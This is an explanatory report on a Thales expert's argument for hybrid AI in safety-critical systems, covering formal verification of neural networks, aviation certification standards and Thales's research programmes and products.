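Mattioli's strictest requirement is that a system does nothing except what it is meant to do. A test samples the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them within stated limits. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) expresses the question that a verification program has to settle as follows:

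∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

Here N is a neural network, P is a condition on its input x, and Q describes an output that must not occur. The formula is used to check whether any input that meets P leads to the forbidden output. If the program shows that no such input exists, the network is safe in this respect for every input that meets P. Suppose a network receives the distance to another aircraft and their closing speed. P could be "less than 6 miles apart and closing", and Q could be "advise the pilot to hold course". A successful proof would cover every such encounter, including untested ones.

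So engineers can sometimes prove things about learned models directly, without any symbolic part in the finished system. This weakens the claim that guarantees require hybrid AI. However, this verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed can increase sharply as networks grow. Cameras make verification harder. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that verification generally works only for networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model mathematically. To state P for the train, engineers would need a formula that covers every picture of a rock.

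One way round this is to prove something about the rest of the system and assume that perception stays within an agreed error, known as a contract. The 2025 paper on compositional verification studied an aircraft that steers along a runway with the help of TaxiNet, a Boeing network that works from images. In a simplified version with invented figures, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a checker stops the aircraft when the estimate reaches 6 metres. The aircraft can drift 1 more metre while it stops, and the runway's edge is 10 metres from the centreline. If the estimate is never wrong by more than e metres, the aircraft stays on the runway whenever

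6 + e + 1 ≤ 10

The contract therefore requires e to be at most 3 metres. An engineer can prove that the checker works under this contract, but the proof does not show that the network's error stays within 3 metres. If the sun is low and the network is wrong by 5 metres, the estimate can be 5.9 metres when the aircraft is already off the runway.

The same holds for probabilities. The chance of leaving the runway is at most the chance that perception breaks its contract plus the chance that something else fails. If perception breaks it on one trip in a thousand, this upper bound is one in a thousand even if nothing else ever fails. Thales's Baptiste Lefevre gave a target of one in ten million for catastrophic failures.

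*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) offers a better way to connect the two parts. The network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single best guess, and a program called a shield blocks unsafe actions. For the train, engineers would take images with known contents and record one minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. They would then set a cut-off so that about 95% of these scores are at or below it. If the cut-off is 0.65, the network must output every label with a probability of at least 0.35. If it assigns 0.55 to the bag and 0.40 to the rock, it outputs both, and the shield allows only an action that is safe for either, so the train brakes.

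This quantifies the uncertainty in perception, but the number holds only if new images resemble those used for calibration. The guarantee also applies to only one step at a time. If each set has a 95% chance of containing the truth and errors are independent, the chance that 100 sets in a row all contain it is about 0.6%. Engineers can require a figure above 95%, but the sets then grow and the train stops for bags more often.

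### What aviation rules cover

Aviation has gone further than most industries in writing rules for AI, and Thales is helping to write them. Fateh Kaakai, one of Mattioli's co-authors on the white paper, co-chairs the group preparing the main standard, ED-324, with a colleague from Airbus. The group belongs to EUROCAE, a European body that sets standards for aviation equipment, and works with the US-based SAE International, which calls the standard ARP6983. The group had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

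According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and will not allow the model to keep learning in service. For airborne systems, it will go only up to development assurance level C. Aviation engineers grade components from A to E by the harm their failure could do, with A for catastrophic failures, so the standard leaves out learned components at the two most demanding levels, A and B.

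That limit gives engineers a reason to adopt the kind of design Mattioli favours. They can sometimes assign a lower level to a component if an independent one guards against its failure. A simple rule-based checker can often meet existing software standards, and could take the more demanding role while a network proposes actions. Thales's air traffic network would still fall outside the first issue because engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a document due in mid-2027.

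EASA is writing the legal requirements for AI in aviation. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with knowledge-based and hybrid systems to follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had yet to publish its responses in September, and a second proposal is due to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

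Guidance is moving faster than law. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, with comments open until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* adds that the draft also includes hybrid systems and separates reasoning engines from ordinary programs with hand-coded rules. This distinction is close to the white paper's division between complex and simple symbolic systems. The concept paper is not binding, so a company that wants approval for a tightly integrated hybrid has no finished aviation rules to follow.

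### Would better testing and monitoring be enough?

An engineer could accept all this and still prefer to leave out the symbolic part. They would instead restrict a learned model to a well-defined ODD, test it on a huge scale, monitor it and retrain it when conditions change. The draft of ED-324 already sets out such a route for less critical functions. An EASA research project has also assessed methods for checking whether data are representative, whether a model will generalise and how robust it is. And if perception causes the worst failures, money might be better spent on improving it than on ontologies.

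Simulation strengthens the case. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below a given limit, engineers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3 divided by the limit. A limit of one failure in ten million therefore requires about 30 million trials. No one could fly that many test flights, but Thales's air traffic network went through 20 million clearances in training alone.

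But the trials must resemble real use, and a simulator contains only what its makers put into it. The count also restarts after each retraining, which is a problem when tanks change their appearance overnight. Testing also can't improve a model that isn't good enough. At the 99% success rate that Thales reported, 30 million trials would produce about 300,000 unsolved conflicts. A correct separation check, however, applies to every manoeuvre the network could propose, including those from later versions, and engineers have to prove it correct only once.

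Monitoring also overlaps with the hybrid approach it might replace. A monitor that keeps aircraft 5 miles apart relies on a rule that people wrote, so a learned model with such a monitor is already a hybrid in the sense that matters for Mattioli's case. EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to the AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked.

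The objection is strongest for perception. A monitor that learns what normal images look like contains no written rules, and where nobody can define the right answer in terms of pixels, testing and monitoring of this kind may be the best evidence available. Even there, engineers can sometimes replace recognition with a simpler measurement. A laser scanner can measure the height of an object on the track without recognising it, and a rule can make the train brake for anything taller than 20 centimetres. The train would then stop for the rock however the camera system classified it. It would also stop for a large plastic bag, and the operator would have to decide how many such delays the extra safety is worth.

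## How does her position fit Thales's research strategy?

Thales' *AI for Critical Systems* (2025), the English version of a position paper Mattioli co-wrote, lists "differentiating technologies" that Thales expects to give it an advantage. Hybrid AI comes first, followed by frugal AI, which needs little data or energy. The list also includes generative AI and embedded AI, which runs on small computers inside equipment such as cameras and radios. The categories overlap, since a physics-informed network is hybrid but can also be frugal. Hybrid AI is therefore a prominent part of the company's plans, but Thales has not committed to building every product this way.

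Since 2019, Thales has also promoted a policy called TrUE AI, for transparent, understandable and ethical AI. The policy describes the qualities a system should have, and hybrid AI is one way to achieve them. The name leaves out validity and security, two of Mattioli's four required properties. For example, an obstacle detector could give a clear reason for every decision and comply with the law, but still miss one rock in fifty.

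Thales expects trustworthiness even from products with no obvious symbolic part. In Thales's *Trustworthy AI*, Thomas Delavallade, one of the company's technical authorities on AI, asks for complete traceability if something goes wrong with the TALIOS pod, which finds targets for the crew of a Rafale fighter. Yet Thales (2026), a June 2026 compendium of the company's AI uses, lists only embedded AI and a Thales neural processor as the pod's technologies.

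### The cortAIx organisation

Thales announced its current AI organisation, cortAIx, on 28 March 2024, when it had about 600 AI specialists. It had earlier used the name for a Canadian centre with about 50 planned jobs. The new organisation has three parts: cortAIx Labs does the research and supplies engineering tools, cortAIx Factory turns AI that works on system data into products, and cortAIx Sensors covers AI for sensor data, such as radar signals. By June 2026, Thales had 800 AI and data specialists and about 100 doctoral students. By then, according to Thales, the shipbuilder Naval Group had bought 20% of the French branch.

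Generative AI, rather than hybrid AI, was the main reason for this expansion. In an interview, Mickael Brossard, chief executive of cortAIx, said the organisation was created because of the rise of generative AI and customers' demand for it. He also named the French language-model company Mistral AI as a partner.

### How much of the position is Mattioli's own?

Colleagues senior to Mattioli share her support for hybrid AI. In Thales's podcast *This is Artificial Intelligence*, David Sadek explains why the company develops it. The podcast's summary gives the reason as "more power and functionality", whereas Mattioli emphasizes what engineers can demonstrate.

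Marko Erman, the chief scientist, is closer to her argument. According to Computer Weekly, he told reporters in Singapore that shark bites rise with ice cream sales because people swim and eat ice cream in warm weather. A model trained on sales could predict bites well in an ordinary summer, but it would fail if shops cut their prices in winter, because sales would rise while few people were swimming. Someone who understands the role of the weather can correct the model. However, explicit knowledge gives the right causes only when the experts have understood them, and a written rule that ice cream attracts sharks would be as wrong as the model.

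Only the 2021 and 2024 talks are Mattioli's alone. The position paper has several authors, so readers can't credit any particular sentence in it to her. Its criticisms of data-driven and symbolic AI are also the same, in much the same order, as those the US defence research agency DARPA (2022) had made earlier when it announced a research programme on hybrid AI. The position paper cites that programme as an example.

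Mattioli did not get the idea from that programme, because DARPA called for proposals in June 2022, four months after her workshop paper and eight months after her 2021 talk. Researchers were already building hybrid AI when she wrote her thesis, but she was an early advocate of using it for critical systems. Her title of senior expert does not show that she set the company's policy.

### Joint research programmes

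In early 2020, Thales and the energy companies EDF and TotalEnergies set up SINCLAIR, a joint laboratory at EDF's site in Saclay, near Paris. It develops AI methods that all three companies need, with a focus on reinforcement learning, simulation and explanations of why a system proposes a solution. The position paper gives these aims but no results. It also explains why a fluent answer isn't enough. Thales calls early ChatGPT persuasive rather than explainable because it would say that an elephant's egg was heavier than a whale's and justify the answer in terms that might convince a child.

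Confiance.ai was a larger French programme on engineering trustworthy AI. Its 13 founding members included Thales, Airbus, Renault and the research bodies CEA and Inria, according to CEA-List. In March 2024 they presented an end-to-end method and a catalogue of software tools. In the position paper, the method is mainly for machine learning, and "knowledge engineering" can complement the work on data.

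The programme's successor, a 48-month project called CSIA, is meant to fill that gap. SystemX, the institute that led Confiance.ai, describes the project in its announcement *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026). Thales is again a partner. One of the project's aims is to extend the method to hybrid systems, including control over knowledge as well as data throughout a system's life. The partners will test the results on about ten cases, including a tool for sequencing aircraft on runways.

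Engineering methods for hybrid AI are therefore less mature than those for learned components, even though Thales recommends hybrid AI partly because it should make approval easier. CSIA runs until about 2030, when Thales thought its hybrid air traffic tool might enter service. This lag matters most for systems that closely combine learning and reasoning, since simple rule-based checkers can often meet existing software standards.

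Thales coordinated ULTIMATE, a European Union project on hybrid AI, from October 2022 to September 2025 with a budget of about €3.5 million, according to *ULTIMATE Project*, a page by the Polish robotics institute Łukasiewicz-PIAP, one of the partners. Others included the Spanish robot maker Robotnik and KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. According to the project's description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, hybrid AI "does not fully address the issue of trust", so the partners planned to develop ways of explaining and testing hybrid systems as well as building them. They chose three problems: detecting faults in satellites, keeping people safe around robots, and coordinating robots that sort and carry goods. By March 2024 they had built first versions but not evaluated them, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

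The satellite work later produced detailed results. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, studied reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. Their system starts from a simple physical model of friction:

friction = D·sign(ω) + V·ω + noise

Here ω is the wheel's spin rate, and sign(ω) is +1 or −1 depending on its direction. D is dry friction, from solid parts rubbing together, and V measures the drag of the lubricant. Suppose D is normally 5 and V is 0.02, so friction at a spin rate of 100 is 7. A reading of 8 could mean that D has risen to 6 or that V has risen to 0.03. At a spin rate of 200, the first fault would give 10 and the second 11, so readings at two speeds can tell them apart.

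The program estimates D and V from a long series of readings and uses simple thresholds to identify two of the four types of fault. The other two show up as patterns of sudden changes in D. The program sorts these changes by size into histograms, and two small neural networks classify the histograms.

On validation data, the system detected 99.6% of faults, and 97.1% of its alarms were real. The share of real alarms would be much lower in orbit, because faults are rarer there than in the labelled data, which contained 3,221 faulty series and 2,000 normal ones. The system raised a false alarm on 1.9% of normal series, so if one series in a thousand were faulty, 100,000 series would produce about 100 true alarms and 1,900 false ones.

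Longuet and colleagues then used a verification program to check whether small disturbances could change the networks' answers. They could do this for each network but not for the whole hybrid system, because its designers had not planned for formal verification. The learned parts were easier to verify than the hand-written processing, which prevented a complete proof. But the physics probably helped make the networks small enough to verify. It reduced thousands of readings to a short histogram, so each network needed only ten units in its hidden layer.

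CORDIS's results page for the ULTIMATE project, *mUlti-Level Trustworthiness to IMprove the Adoption of hybrid arTificial intelligencE*, lists no publications by Mattioli. She is linked to the project through Michel Barreteau, a co-author of the engineering white paper. He presented ULTIMATE's work at a European event in February 2025, according to AIODP's *Trustworthy AI Cluster* (2025).

### Hybrid AI in Thales's products

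Thales said in a statement for the February 2025 Paris AI summit that its hybrid AI was already in more than 100 products (Mönch, *Thales at the AI Action Summit*). However, of the 25 entries in the June 2026 compendium that list the technologies used, only two include "hybrid AI". Another seven combine learning with symbolic AI or a constraint solver, so they could reasonably count as hybrid too.

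| Product or use | Techniques Thales lists | Headline gain |
|---|---|---|
| MD MSS, a military situation display | Hybrid AI, frugal learning | No figure |
| Control of drone and robot teams | Hybrid AI, optimisation, distributed decisions | Fleets ten times larger |
| SkyView, air defence command | Machine learning, symbolic AI, rules | Decisions 120 times faster |
| MINDS, image intelligence | Language model, symbolic AI | Analysis four times faster |
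| HexaForce, military command | Language model, symbolic AI, ontology | Tenfold efficiency |
| ANTICIPE, command assistant | Language model, symbolic AI, ontology | Minutes instead of days |
| Missionfit, deployment planning | Machine learning, symbolic AI, optimisation | No figure |
| Maintenance Optimizer, ship maintenance | Symbolic AI, constraints, generative AI | Five-year plan in under a minute |
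| TopSky Sequencer, airport traffic | Neural networks, constraint solver | Setup ten times faster |

The compendium is a selection, so it doesn't disprove the figure of 100, and more of its entries would qualify as hybrid under the position paper's broad definition. But the label seems to depend on the audience. Computer Weekly presented a radar classifier for drones as an example of hybrid AI, with 35% better identification and 70% fewer false alarms. The compendium's entry on air defence radars, which also covers recognising drones, lists only deep learning.

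A list of techniques also does not show that they work together. SkyView has a learned tool that helps operators separate real aircraft from false radar tracks, and a symbolic identification process that Thales has used for more than 30 years. The entry does not say whether either can correct the other. Thales still plans to add the generative part of Maintenance Optimizer, so that planners can use ordinary language.

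Most of the gains are in speed, and the compendium doesn't explain how Thales measured them. None is presented as a gain over a purely learned system. Thales describes a test of ANTICIPE during a NATO exercise in October 2023, in which ten people using the assistant worked in parallel with a headquarters of 1,000. The entry gives the system's performance targets but not the result of the comparison. Thales credits machine learning with TopSky Sequencer's faster setup, because operators no longer have to enter long lists of parameters by hand. Here learning reduced the need for people to write knowledge down, which is a weakness of explicit knowledge.

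The compendium also includes a possible counterexample, a system for hunting sea mines called Pathmaster. A British naval authority certified it to operate without a crew on board. Its entry lists machine learning, embedded AI and neural networks, but not hybrid or symbolic AI. The boat plans routes around obstacles, so it may contain explicit rules that the entry leaves out, but Thales did not present hybrid AI as the reason for the approval.

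### Commercial interest and outside support

Mattioli's position suits Thales, her employer, because it raises the value of physical models, operating rules and certification experience, all of which the company has in abundance. According to the compendium, there is "no useful AI without perfect domain knowledge". Thales has less control over data, because armed forces hold most of the operational data a military model would need. If a general-purpose model could safely run a command post on its own, customers would have less reason to pay for Thales's expertise.

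HexaForce, which went on sale in September 2026, fits this strategy. Customers can plug in a language model of their choice (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software*), and Thales supplies the system around it, including connections to older military software. The company can therefore profit from better language models without building the best one. In October 2026 it also announced a project with the Canadian company Cohere to bring AI agents into naval maintenance (WebWire, *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*). Thales has no commercial need to oppose data-driven AI.

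Patrick Moreau, the Thales vice-president responsible for HexaForce, stressed in an interview with Ruitenberg that an operator chooses among the proposed actions and that nothing happens automatically. But Thales also wants users to be able to plan 1,000 target missions a day, or one every 86 seconds around the clock. Even with many operators sharing that work, their approval would mean little unless they could quickly understand and check each proposal, which is the problem Mattioli raises with her example of the pilot.

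Support from public bodies makes it less likely that the case for hybrid AI is only a sales argument. DARPA, which funds technology that the US military might use, does not sell Thales products. Its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme funds systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning. The research institute SRI received a $5.4 million grant from the programme, according to its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. The European Space Agency has backed a similar design for navigation. ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-087 bis* (2026) describes a system that combines satellite positioning with a learned program that estimates movement from camera images. A "safety cage" detects faults and adjusts how much each source contributes.

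DARPA's goal differs from Mattioli's in how fully a system's task must be specified. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task". A reconnaissance drone, for example, may have to deal with situations its orders don't cover. Mattioli's definition of validity, by contrast, requires engineers to know everything the system should do, so that they can show it does nothing else.

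Public funding also shows only that an agency considers a problem important and an approach promising. The planned tests would be stronger evidence. ANSR's tests were to begin in game environments and end with a fully autonomous reconnaissance mission in a live exercise, according to SpaceWar. DARPA chose Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate other teams' systems.
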